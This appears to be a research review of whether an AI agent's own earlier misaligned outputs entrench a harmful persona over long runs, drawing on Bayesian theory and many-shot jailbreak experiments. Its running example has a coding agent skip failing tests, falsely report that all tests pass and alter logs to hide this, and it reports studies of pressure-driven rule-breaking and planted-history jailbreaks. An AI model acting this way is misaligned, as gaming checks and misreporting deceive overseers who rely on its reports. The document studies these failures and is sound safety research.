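# Whether a language model's own earlier outputs can entrench a misaligned persona over long agent runs

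## What the loop is and what would count as evidence for it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Such models can be turned into agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision by running commands, editing files and searching the web. An agent reads its own earlier words and actions before every new step, so one dishonest or harmful step may make another more likely. Some AI safety researchers worry that over a long run this effect could build on itself until the model settles into a harmful character that no longer depends on whatever first triggered it.

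Whether a model's earlier outputs entrench a misaligned persona is hard to test, because its behavior can worsen during a run for reasons unrelated to reading those outputs.

### How a model comes to read its own output

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. The text the model reads at each step is its *context*, so after the first token the context includes the model's own output. Chat software labels each passage as coming from, for example, the user or the assistant, but those labels are also tokens in the context. The model has no separate memory of having written anything.

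An agent runs the same procedure inside a bigger loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model writes either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If it writes a tool request, the software runs the command, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the user gets a reply, and a big job can take hours. Codex also appends the model's *thinking*, the reasoning text that developers train many current models to write before an answer or action.

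Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which Bolin explains as a way to reuse earlier computation. As a side effect, a false statement at step 40 is still there, word for word, at step 200, unless the context fills up first. Every model has a maximum length of text it can handle, so when a Codex run passes a set threshold, the software performs *compaction*, which replaces the long history with a much shorter substitute.

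A run's *trajectory* is the full record of its messages, thinking, actions and tool results. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during a run, so any change in its behaviour between step 1 and step 200 must come from the text in its context or from chance.

### The character in the text

How a model responds to that text depends on how its developers trained it. In the first phase, pre-training, it learns to predict enormous amounts of mostly human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting such writing well means learning to simulate the people and fictional characters in it. They call these characters *personas*. Each has stable traits, which the model's outputs express. The second phase, post-training, adjusts the model to play one persona, a helpful character known as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete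 this account is, and they leave open whether a model might have aims of its own, separate from the character's.

Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a journalist's explainer, gives the plainest account of the loop. A chatbot endorses a user's false theory, and the endorsement becomes part of the context. Because the model is trained to predict text from its context, it is now more likely to endorse the next false claim too. Over many turns the character may drift away from the Assistant, which researchers call *persona drift*. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that planted errors led to more errors, and they coined the name *self-conditioning* for the effect of a model's earlier outputs on its later ones. They found no such effect in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. The errors they studied were also wrong sums, not misconduct.

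### Four links

Four things have to happen, in order, for a model's earlier outputs to entrench a misaligned persona over a long run. To tell them apart, suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its billing system to a new database, and to stop only when all 212 tests pass.

At step 40, a test of how the system rounds refunds fails for the fifth time. The agent marks the test as skipped and writes in its progress log that everything passes. This is *misaligned* behaviour, meaning that it pursues an end or uses a means that the developer and the user did not intend and would reject. The first misaligned output in a trajectory is the *seed*, whether it came from a badly worded instruction, chance in token sampling, or something else.

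At step 41 the agent reads the seed back. Its context now holds the command that disabled the test, the false log entry and perhaps some thinking that justified both. This link can break, even though it looks automatic. Some set-ups remove old thinking, and compaction might leave only the claim that the test suite passes. The agent would then keep repeating a falsehood with no record of having made it up.

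In *amplification*, each further misaligned output raises the chance of the next one, or its severity. For example, an agent that has already skipped one failed test skips a second at step 75, which an agent with a clean record would fix honestly 98 times in 100. At step 110 it edits the log so that a reviewer won't notice either skipped test. *Carryover* is a weaker pattern, which requires only that a behaviour be more likely in one turn if it occurred in the turn before. If the chance of skipping a failed test rises from 2% to 10% after the first offence and is still 10% after the sixth, the agent shows carryover without amplification.

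*Entrenchment* means that the misaligned behaviour continues after its trigger has gone, and that a return to normal becomes less likely the longer the behaviour lasts. Suppose that at step 130 the user supplies the rounding rule the agent had been missing, which makes every remaining test easy to fix. If the agent then goes back to honest work, the misaligned behaviour was not entrenched. The second condition concerns how the chance of reverting changes over time. If that chance stays at one in four at every step, misaligned spells last four steps on average, and a run of several hundred steps will contain many recoveries. If it instead shrinks to one in forty after ten misaligned steps, and to one in four hundred after fifty, the agent will probably stay misaligned until the run ends.

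Each link in the loop needs its own evidence, because a model could easily copy its last bad action and still stop misbehaving as soon as someone fixes the underlying problem.

### Three explanations that need no loop

Suppose a model skips a test, skips another, and then doctors a log. An engineer who reads the finished trajectory and concludes that the first act led to the others could be wrong in at least three ways.

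The simplest explanation is that the pressure continued. The agent skipped the first test because it could not make the test pass honestly, and it had the same problem with the later tests. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) shows how much pressure alone can change an agent's behavior. Each scenario offers an agent a safe tool and a forbidden one that would do the same job. The safe tool keeps returning errors while messages add deadlines, shortages or other incentives. Models chose the forbidden tool much more often under high pressure than under none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate reached 79% under pressure.

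Jiang and Tang (2026) argue in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that pressure can also build up during a run without anyone adding it, as acceptable options disappear and the consequences of failure get worse. In a preliminary test, they stretched a travel-planning task past fifty steps and, in a separate variant, made the tools unreliable. Agents broke more constraints with either change. But a longer run also produces a longer text with more of the agent's own earlier mistakes in it, so pressure, length and a loop explain the result about equally well.

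Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines pressure more closely, using coding tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. Researchers gave these tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tracked a pattern of internal activity linked to the concept of desperation. In their worked example, the pattern rose after each failed attempt, spiked as the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. Artificially strengthening the pattern made cheating more common across a set of similar tasks, so it is a cause of cheating. In the worked example, the internal state that had pushed the model towards cheating faded when the pressure did, even though the cheat was still in the context. That counts somewhat against entrenchment, although one example cannot show how the model would have treated the next failing test.

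To separate the effect of pressure from that of a loop, a researcher can change one at a time. When the researcher removes the pressure but keeps the history of misbehavior, the agent should go on misbehaving if a loop is at work and improve if pressure explains everything. When the researcher keeps the pressure but cleans up the history, the agent should improve if a loop is at work and carry on as before if pressure explains everything.

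Context length is another possible explanation. Isabella He (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes *context rot*, the finding that models recall information less accurately as their context grows. An agent that has lost track of a rule against skipping tests may well skip some. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful requests to agents with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell by at least half from near 80%. The padding contained no misconduct for either model to imitate. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text also makes individual answers from the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 flip, though average accuracy tends to hide this.

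The obvious comparison is a history of the same length without the misconduct, but researchers disagree about what should fill the space. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance generally fell even when the filler was blank space or was hidden from the model with its positions kept. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, also hid the filler, using a task of looking up one fact in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Filling the space with statements in the same format as the fact, some of which contradicted it, cut accuracy to between 11% and 21%. Liu tested only models of at most three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and looking up a fact is very different from deciding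 whether to cheat. Still, the advice to use visible, ordinary text as the control seems sound.

Neutral text and an equally long record of honest work would both be good controls for the coding agent's dishonest history. It would be worth running both, because honest work may itself push the agent towards honesty. The agent could then behave differently after honest and dishonest histories even if the dishonest one did no harm.

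The remaining explanation is that the agent was misaligned from the start. In economics, Heckman (1981) addresses the same problem in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, which considers why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Losing a job may damage a person's prospects, which he calls true state dependence. Or some people may always have been more likely to lose jobs, and their past unemployment only identifies them, which he calls spurious state dependence.

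Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red means that the event happens. If people hold urns with different mixtures that never change, someone who has drawn a lot of red will probably draw red again, even though no draw has affected any other. If everyone starts with the same mixture and each red draw adds more red balls, past draws change the odds of later ones, as in the loop. In a third case, the urn's contents change between draws regardless of what came out, which resembles mounting pressure or a lengthening context. In another variant, the first black draw removes all the red balls added during the current streak. Such an agent could escalate, but a single honest step would restore its original odds.

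The risk of mistaking correlation between missteps for causation is greatest when researchers pool many runs. Some tasks are more likely to elicit cheating than others, and some models cheat at a steady rate whenever they can. Runs with an early misstep will then contain more late ones, even if no misstep caused another. Heckman shows that a regression overstates the effect of past experience in the same way when it pools people without giving each their own baseline.

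Unlike him, people who study language models can run the same case again. They can copy the billing run at step 39 and sample step 40 a thousand times. The copies share a model, a task and a context, so only the random choice of tokens decides which of them hide the skipped test. If those copies later misbehave more than the others, what happened at step 40 caused the difference. But the skipped test also sits in the company's files, and an agent that has hidden it now has something to cover up. To isolate the effect of the agent reading its own words, the experimenter has to restore the files, or leave them as they are with a record that blames someone else for the skipped test.

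### Who wrote the history

Seeds can be rare, so many researchers supply one. They use a *planted history*, also called a *prefill*, which is a set of earlier turns that they write or edit and show to the model as its own. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models a record of three harmful actions and asked each to choose the next action, with thinking off where the provider allowed it. Under a neutral prompt, the leading Claude and GPT models chose a harmful action in none of 100 scenarios, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48. A single choice can show whether a model continues a harmful course, but not whether it would have started one or how it would behave fifty steps later.

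Sometimes another model writes the history. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), one model leaves a misaligned note in memory, and a fresh copy or a different model inherits it and may act on it. The last case is a *free-running trajectory*, in which the model produced all of its own earlier turns. All four links can appear together only in this case, which is also where the competing explanations are hardest to rule out.

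| Who wrote the history | Typical set-up | Links it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experimenter | Planted history, followed by one or more free choices | Reading back; amplification, if the amount of bad history varies; entrenchment, if the trigger goes away and the run continues | Whether the model would ever produce the seed, and whether it responds to planted text as it would to its own |
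| Another model | A half-finished run or a memory note that a new model takes over | The same links as a planted history, with text that a model really produced | Whether a model's own words affect it more than another model's would |
| The model itself | Free-running trajectory: a long conversation, a long agent run or a real incident | All four | Pressure, length and prior disposition, unless researchers also copy the run midway or swap its history |

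## What theory predicts when a model treats its own words as evidence

Suppose a model treats each act in its context as evidence about the character who committed it. A bad act should then make later misconduct in that run more likely, whether an experimenter inserted it or the model produced the same words itself. Averaged over many runs, inserting a bad act should make later misconduct more common, but an ideal predictor that writes its own history should misbehave no more often at step 200 than at step 1.

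### Evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues apply this idea to training as well as to conversation. Under their persona selection model, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. This explains an otherwise odd result called emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned (trained further) on insecure code also began to express a wish to harm humans. People who slip security holes into someone's code are more likely to be malicious, so the code is evidence of malice. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, writing it is evidence only of obedience, and the broader misalignment does not appear.

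The same logic should hold for text in the model's context. In one example from Marks and colleagues, experimenters started Claude Opus 4's thinking with half a sentence about a secret goal it should be careful not to reveal. The model completed the sentence with the goal of making paperclips, a common motive of AIs in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged that goal, and think the model drew on fictional AIs from its pre-training text.

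A context can only bring out a misaligned persona that the model can already represent. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, any difference in internal activity had to come from the description. The differences from four unrelated subject areas, including code and sports, lay along much the same few directions, overlapping 657 times as much as random directions would.

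Nadaf then tested whether these directions affect the model's behavior. After ordinary fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data, 27.7% of the model's answers were broadly misaligned. Removing the directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced that to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. This is good evidence that the model already had a misaligned persona before anyone trained it to misbehave. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behavior in the training data, so the intervention was imprecise. Nadaf studied only one mid-sized model that had already been through post-training, so the results don't show where the directions came from. Nadaf also did not test whether a model's own earlier outputs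 shift its activations along these directions.

### What one bad step does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the push. Take the odds of the misaligned persona against the aligned one, and work in logarithms so that the evidence from successive steps adds up:

**log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios**

The prior odds are the odds of the misaligned persona against the aligned one before the run starts. A step's likelihood ratio is the probability that the misaligned persona would act that way, divided by the probability that the aligned one would. Researchers call the resulting probability the model's *belief* in a persona, meaning the weight that the persona carries in the model's predictions. The term doesn't imply that the model has opinions or awareness.

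Suppose the misaligned persona has a prior of 5% and acts badly in 50% of steps, while the aligned persona does so in 1%. Each bad step then multiplies the odds of the misaligned persona by 50, and each good step multiplies them by about 0.505.

| History so far | Belief in the misaligned persona | Chance that the next step is bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.5% |
| One good step | 2.6% | 2.3% |
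| One bad step | 72% | 37% |
| Two bad steps | 99% | 50% |
| One bad step, then one good | 57% | 29% |
| Ten good steps, then one bad | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Here, two bad steps bring the belief close to certainty. The agent then misbehaves at the misaligned persona's own rate of 50% and gets no worse. Recovery is slower, since it takes about six good steps to cancel one bad one.

The last row is more reassuring, because it shows that a clean record protects the agent. If the billing agent had passed up ten real opportunities to cheat before it skipped its first test, the skipped test would barely change an exact Bayesian predictor's estimate of which persona is acting. But much of an agent's work, such as printing a file, doesn't add to that record, because both personas would do the same thing.

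Real models seem to discount evidence as it piles up. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this with the formula

**log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am**

where *b* is the log prior odds, *N* is the number of examples in the context that fit the persona, and γ sets how much evidence they carry. The exponent makes the count sublinear: if α is 0.5, four times as many examples provide only twice the evidence. The last term covers *activation steering*, in which researchers add a vector of strength *m* to the model's internal activity, as Nadaf did with the persona directions. In this formula, steering acts like a change in the prior.

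Converting log odds into a probability gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose a persona starts at one in a thousand, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. Ten examples raise the belief to only about 2%, 48 bring it to 50%, and 100 bring it to 96%. The crossing point, where the log odds reach zero, is

**N\* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))**

Without the discount (α = 0), seven examples would have been enough. An agent could therefore read back many small lapses with little visible effect and then change abruptly. The formula closely fits how small models respond to planted examples. But Bigelow and colleagues consider only two alternatives at a time, a persona and its absence, and their main examples all point towards the persona, whereas an agent's history is usually more mixed.

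### When the model supplies its own evidence

When the model chooses its own steps, its belief in the misaligned persona is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. For example, if 10,000 copies each start with a 5% belief, about 345 act badly at the first step, and their belief rises to 72%. The other 9,655 act well, and theirs falls to 2.6%. The rises and falls cancel exactly, so the average belief is still 5%.

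As the evidence builds up, the individual copies move away from 5%, with about 500 settling on the misaligned persona and about 9,500 on the aligned one. At step 200, the misaligned group commits about 250 bad acts and the aligned group about 95, for the same total of 345. An engineer who read one of the 500 misaligned logs would find a first slip, then a higher rate of misconduct with no lasting recovery, while the company running all 10,000 copies would see no overall increase.

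The logs would look the same if each copy had been randomly assigned a persona before step 1 and nothing it wrote had made any difference. This equivalence rests on a theorem of de Finetti's. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the theorem to connect Bayesian prediction with *exchangeability*, the condition that the order of events does not affect their joint probability. In Heckman's terms, true state dependence, where earlier outputs change later ones, and spurious state dependence, where a fixed persona produces both, can leave identical records. An experimenter can tell them apart by inserting a bad act into the history. The Bayesian predictor will then behave worse, whereas a copy whose persona was fixed beforehand will carry on as before.

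The average stays level only if the model predicts exactly as Bayes' rule requires, the software samples from the predicted probabilities without altering them, and no text comes from anywhere else. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) makes the general point that Bayesian predictions are martingales when the data follow the predictor's own prior forecast, but that this isn't guaranteed for data from other sources. A planted bad act, the simplest violation of these conditions, raises all 10,000 copies to 72% at once, so a planted history can greatly affect a model whose trajectories never drift when it runs freely.

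Many deployed agents also break the sampling condition. Developers often lower the sampling *temperature*, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. If each step in the worked example were a single choice, a temperature of 0.5 would cut the chance of a bad first step from 3.5% to about 0.1%, and the average belief after that step would fall to 2.7%. But if a misaligned persona that acts badly in 80% of steps were already established, the same setting would raise that rate to 94%, making the persona harder to leave.

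Feedback from the environment can raise or lower the model's average belief in the misaligned persona. Test results and users' replies don't change the average as long as each outcome occurs about as often as the model predicts. If users approve of shortcuts more often than predicted, and such approval tends to accompany dishonest characters in the training text, the average will rise. Frequent corrections could lower it. Post-training is harder to reason about because it adjusts the model towards outputs its developers prefer, so the model's probabilities are no longer simply forecasts of what some writer would put next.

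### The Waluigi argument

A well-known forum post from March 2023, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. It is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. It claims that training a model to have a good property makes the opposite property easier to bring out, partly because fiction is full of characters who break rules and heroes with a matching villain. A later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, separates that claim from a stronger one, which it calls the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture, that bad characters are *attractors*, patterns that trajectories from different starting points settle into.

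The argument for collapse assumes that a bad character can pretend to be good, but a good character does not behave badly. Good behavior therefore never rules out the bad character, while one bad act permanently rules out the good one. Since every step carries some risk of a bad act, the post concludes that a long enough conversation will end with the bad character in control. Its evidence is early conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned rude and did not turn polite again. People collected these conversations because the chatbot behaved badly, so they are a poor guide to how often it recovered.

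Readers soon found the flaw. One commenter imagined a good character who always outputs A and a bad one who outputs A or B with equal chance, each with a prior of 50%. Every A doubles the odds in favor of the good character, so the risk that the next output is B keeps shrinking. The chance of ever seeing a B therefore approaches 50%, the prior probability of the bad character, rather than 100%. If that prior is 5%, the chance approaches 5%. With the same 5% prior, a standard inequality for martingales limits the chance that a run ever reaches a 50% belief in the misaligned persona to one in ten, however long the run lasts.

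One reply is that any bad characters who survive training would be deceptive from the outset. If they pretended perfectly, good behavior would provide no evidence against them. The belief that the character is bad would then stay at 5% instead of falling, but it still would not rise on average.

Limited memory is a more serious problem. If the model can read only the last ten outputs, the bad character's probability can't fall below 1 in 1,025, the level it reaches after ten A's in a row. If the bad character also outputs only B once exposed, the model will eventually get stuck on B, after about 2,000 further steps on average. But the wait roughly doubles with each extra output the model can read, reaching about two million steps with a window of twenty. Today's contexts can hold far more than twenty agent actions, so forgetting alone poses little danger in this toy case. Forgetting could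 matter more if compaction keeps discarding an agent's clean record. After this exchange, the author conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable" and pointed out that a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word endlessly.

One commenter points out that in fiction, apparently good characters turn out to be bad more often than villains reform, and the martingale objection does not refute this point. The worked example assumes that each persona's habits stay fixed, but an exact predictor of such stories would also have to reproduce their changes of character. If good characters turned permanently bad at a rate of one in a thousand per step, 18% of them would have turned by step 200. The model would then drift towards misconduct without making any error of inference. Experiments are needed to determine whether an agent's work log resembles that sort of story closely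 enough for this to happen.

### How far real models depart from the ideal

Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property by giving models a series of random coin flips, having them generate more, and checking whether their predictions shifted on average as they read their own generated flips. With 50 flips to start from and 25 to generate, most models from Llama 2 to GPT-3.5 stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 often did not. Departures from that range became more common when the models generated 100 flips. Most of the models also failed when the data were draws from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models with results shown for a simple medical task, both failed it.

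Falck and colleagues call these shifts *introspective hallucinations* because the model's predictions change even though it has learned nothing new. They suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may be one reason GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on coin flips. They also note that small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, it has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 200 steps.

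The shifts need not keep growing. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Its average probabilities moved noticeably over roughly the first five answers, then levelled off. Starting it with five answers it had given separately removed most of the early movement, and fine-tuning it to be consistent with itself also helped. Kim and colleagues suggest that a few past answers are too little to pin down the predictions, while a longer list summarizes the model's own uncertainty. A level average is necessary for the predictions to form a martingale, but it does not prove that they do. Even so, we would expect this pattern from a model that is settling down, not from one in a runaway loop.

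Open-ended reasoning gives a less comfortable result. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, compared the opinion a model expressed at the start of its reasoning with the one it expressed at the end, on forecasts, contested moral and political questions, and decisions about academic papers. A separate model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. They then fitted the line

**change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error**

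For a Bayesian reasoner, β₁ should be zero, because the current belief alone should not predict which way new evidence will move it. A positive β₁ means that high starting beliefs tend to rise further, relative to low ones. He et al. found this pattern across models, subjects and prompts, and where they could check the answers, a higher β₁ went with lower accuracy. They call it *belief entrenchment*, which is narrower than the entrenchment of a persona because it describes a model becoming more convinced of an opinion within one piece of reasoning. An agent that initially thinks a failing test is probably not worth fixing could plausibly become more convinced of that as it reasons.

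These experiments show that the ideal result does not hold exactly for real models. They don't show that departures from it favor misaligned personas, and there is no general reason why they should. In the worked example, if a model gave each log likelihood ratio half its proper weight, its average belief in the misaligned persona would fall from 5% to 4.4% after one step.

*A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it*, a forum post, argues that the errors could push a model in a harmful direction. It accepts that an idealized model would not drift. But real models learn to predict text that other people wrote, and ordinary pre-training never penalizes errors that build up only when a model reads its own output. If those errors slightly favored characters more goal-directed and more aware of their situation, such characters could gain influence over thousands of steps. The post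 presents this as an intuition and offers no measurements. It is right that pre-training does not penalize such errors, but later training on a model's own outputs can penalize at least some of them.

### Whether an agent should learn from its own actions

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that an agent should not treat its own acts as evidence, contrary to what we have assumed so far. In their simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. Anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can safely infer that the prize is there.

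Then the model takes over, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and reads back its choice. It learned from the records that the person choosing opens the box with the prize, so it concludes that the prize must be in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have become equally certain that the prize was there. The correct probability for box 1 is still one half, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

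The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, which Ortega and colleagues write as do(*a*). For a hidden fact θ, an action *a* and an observation *o*, the two ways of updating are:

**Treating the action as evidence:** P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

**Treating it as an intervention:** P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The intervention formula omits the term for how likely the expert would have been to take that action. The agent can still learn about the hidden fact from the results of its action, but not from the action itself.

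The mistake does harm when it repeats. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent imitating an expert who usually picked the best of five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. When the agent treated its past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs they print it settled on a bad machine. When it instead treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

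In the worked example, the causal treatment removes the loop. A bad step leaves the belief at 5%, so every run of 200 steps contains about seven bad acts, scattered at random. When the model treats its acts as evidence, the average is also about seven, but one run in twenty contains about a hundred bad acts and the others contain about two each. Scattered lapses are probably easier to tolerate if each does little harm, while a hundred bad acts by the same agent could include a cover-up.

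A model that infers its persona from its own acts is less obviously making a mistake than the model in the boxes example, where the prize is in one box whatever the model writes. No comparable fact settles which character a piece of text is about, and a narrator who lies once has given readers a reason to expect more lies. But developers did choose a character, the Assistant, so if an unlucky token makes the Assistant skip a test, that accident is not a reason for the model to switch to a worse character.

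Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when outside information leaves little doubt about the hidden fact. An agent with detailed instructions and a user who replies often should therefore be less exposed to the problem than one that works alone for hours on a vague request and reads mostly its own output.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study the same error, which they call *auto-suggestive delusion*, in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. In their example, a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". It then treats the guess in its context as the statement of someone who knew, and continues as if Maxwell were the author. The coding agent's false log entry could have the same effect. After writing that every test passes, the agent may later plan as if that were true, without any change of persona. To an observer, this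 could look like a second, deliberate lie.

They also describe a related error about the agent's own identity. A model that has learned from many weak players may avoid a strategy that needs several good moves in a row, because it predicts that whoever is playing will blunder later. In their three-round card game, one opening guarantees a win if the player follows it up correctly, but only a third of the winning random players start that way. A model imitating the winners will therefore usually choose the other opening, even though it could have followed up the better one correctly.

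A larger model or more data of the same kind would not fix either error, since both come from predicting the data correctly. Training the model on the results of its own actions can fix them, as Douglas and colleagues showed with a padlock that had fifteen switches. The experts in the training data knew the whole combination, but five of its settings changed from game to game and the model had no way to learn them. The model still predicted that the lock would open after it set those switches, as it always had for the experts. Further training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, reduced a measure of this false confidence from 1.386 to 0.177.

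The padlock model was tiny, and Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models. Post-training often includes a model's own outputs, so current agents may already have lost some of the tendency. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which would fit that explanation, although thinking may help for other reasons. Whether such training also reduces the tendency for misconduct probably depends on what the training runs contain. A model that has often guessed wrong in training and seen the guess fail could learn that its guesses are unreliable, but if it has rarely cheated and then gone back to honest work, it has had much less chance to learn that one bad act need not lead to another.

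## Experiments that plant a history of bad answers

The most direct way to test how a record of misconduct affects a model is to plant one, then compare the model's next response with its response after a clean history or no history. Varying the number of bad turns also tests whether more of them strengthen the effect.

### Many-shot prompting

Histories of this kind became practical during 2023, when the longest contexts grew from about 4,000 tokens to ten million. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled a model's context with up to hundreds of question-and-answer pairs in which the assistant did something its developer had trained it not to do. A *jailbreak* is an input that defeats such training, and a *shot* is one example. Another model wrote the examples, so the tested model had not produced any of the answers in its supposed history.

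The tests covered requests for help with harmful acts, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and harmless questions that gave the assistant a chance to insult the user. Claude 2.0 behaved as its developer intended when the prompt contained five examples of bad answers, but misbehaved consistently when it contained 256. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give bad answers. On the harmful requests, the rate of bad answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

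The effect of adding examples followed a power law:

**−(average log probability of the bad response) = Cn^(−α) + K**

Here *n* is the number of examples, *C* sets the starting level, α sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and *K* is a floor. If *C* is 8, α is 0.5 and *K* is zero, the typical probability of the bad response is 0.03% after one example, 1.8% after four, 14% after sixteen, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. A researcher who drew twenty responses at each number of examples would probably miss the difference between one and four, although the probability rises more than fiftyfold.

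Counting bad answers can miss an increase in a very small risk, which is why Anil and colleagues also measured log probabilities. This is also a reason to be cautious about Rodríguez Salgado's finding that the leading Claude and GPT models chose no harmful action in 100 scenarios. A count of zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a planted history could have made a very small risk many times larger without anyone noticing.

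Models learned harmless tasks from examples along the same kind of curve, so Anil and colleagues suspect that many-shot prompting works through ordinary *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If so, developers may struggle to remove the weakness without also removing an ability users want. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples on many tasks. Standard safety training made the bad response initially less likely but did not reduce α. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but flattened it by training the model on many-shot prompts.

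The variety of the examples also mattered. When the final request involved deception, examples of discrimination alone did not work, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. A change of persona would easily explain this, since an assistant that has helped with many types of wrongdoing will probably help with anything, while one that has helped with only one type may have a single blind spot. The model could equally have learned a general rule to answer whatever the user asks, without any change of character. On either account, a coding agent that has skipped fifty tests could become very likely to skip the next one without becoming more likely to leak customer data.

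It is less clear whether the model has to take the planted words as its own for them to affect it. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels that mark who is speaking, the whole curve moved up or down but its slope barely changed. That suggests the model was learning from the pattern regardless of who seemed to have produced it. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the real assistant labels with imitations, however, the curve became flatter on three of their four datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, text that carries the assistant's own label seems to have more influence than the same text without it.

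### Newer models

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, ran a shorter version of the experiment on more recent models, with no more than twelve examples. In the text version of the test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose as follows:

| Planted bad examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 19% |
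| 4 | 29% | 38% |
| 8 | 36% | 40% |
| 12 | 47% | 51% |

These numbers overstate the effect of a plain history, because Zhang and colleagues had altered the examples to make them more effective and both models gave some harmful answers even with no examples. Still, the rate of harmful answers clearly rose with the number of examples in all seven models they tested. It also rose when they spread the examples over the turns of a conversation, which is closer to an agent's situation. There, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate went from 24% with one example to 47% with eight.

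Zhang and colleagues also mixed bad examples with good ones, keeping the total at eight. GPT-5.4's rate was 12% with two bad examples and six good ones, and 36% with eight bad ones. They take this as a sign that good examples act as counter-evidence, as a Bayesian account predicts, but the mixtures with more good examples also had fewer bad ones. With the number of bad examples held at four, adding four good ones lowered Gemini 3.5's rate from 38% to 30%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 29%. The bad examples were built to be persuasive, so this result may not hold for less persuasive ones.

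Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the internal activity of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as each read the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bad examples. They plotted the results on a map that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The request moved steadily from among the harmful requests after one example to among the harmless ones after sixteen.

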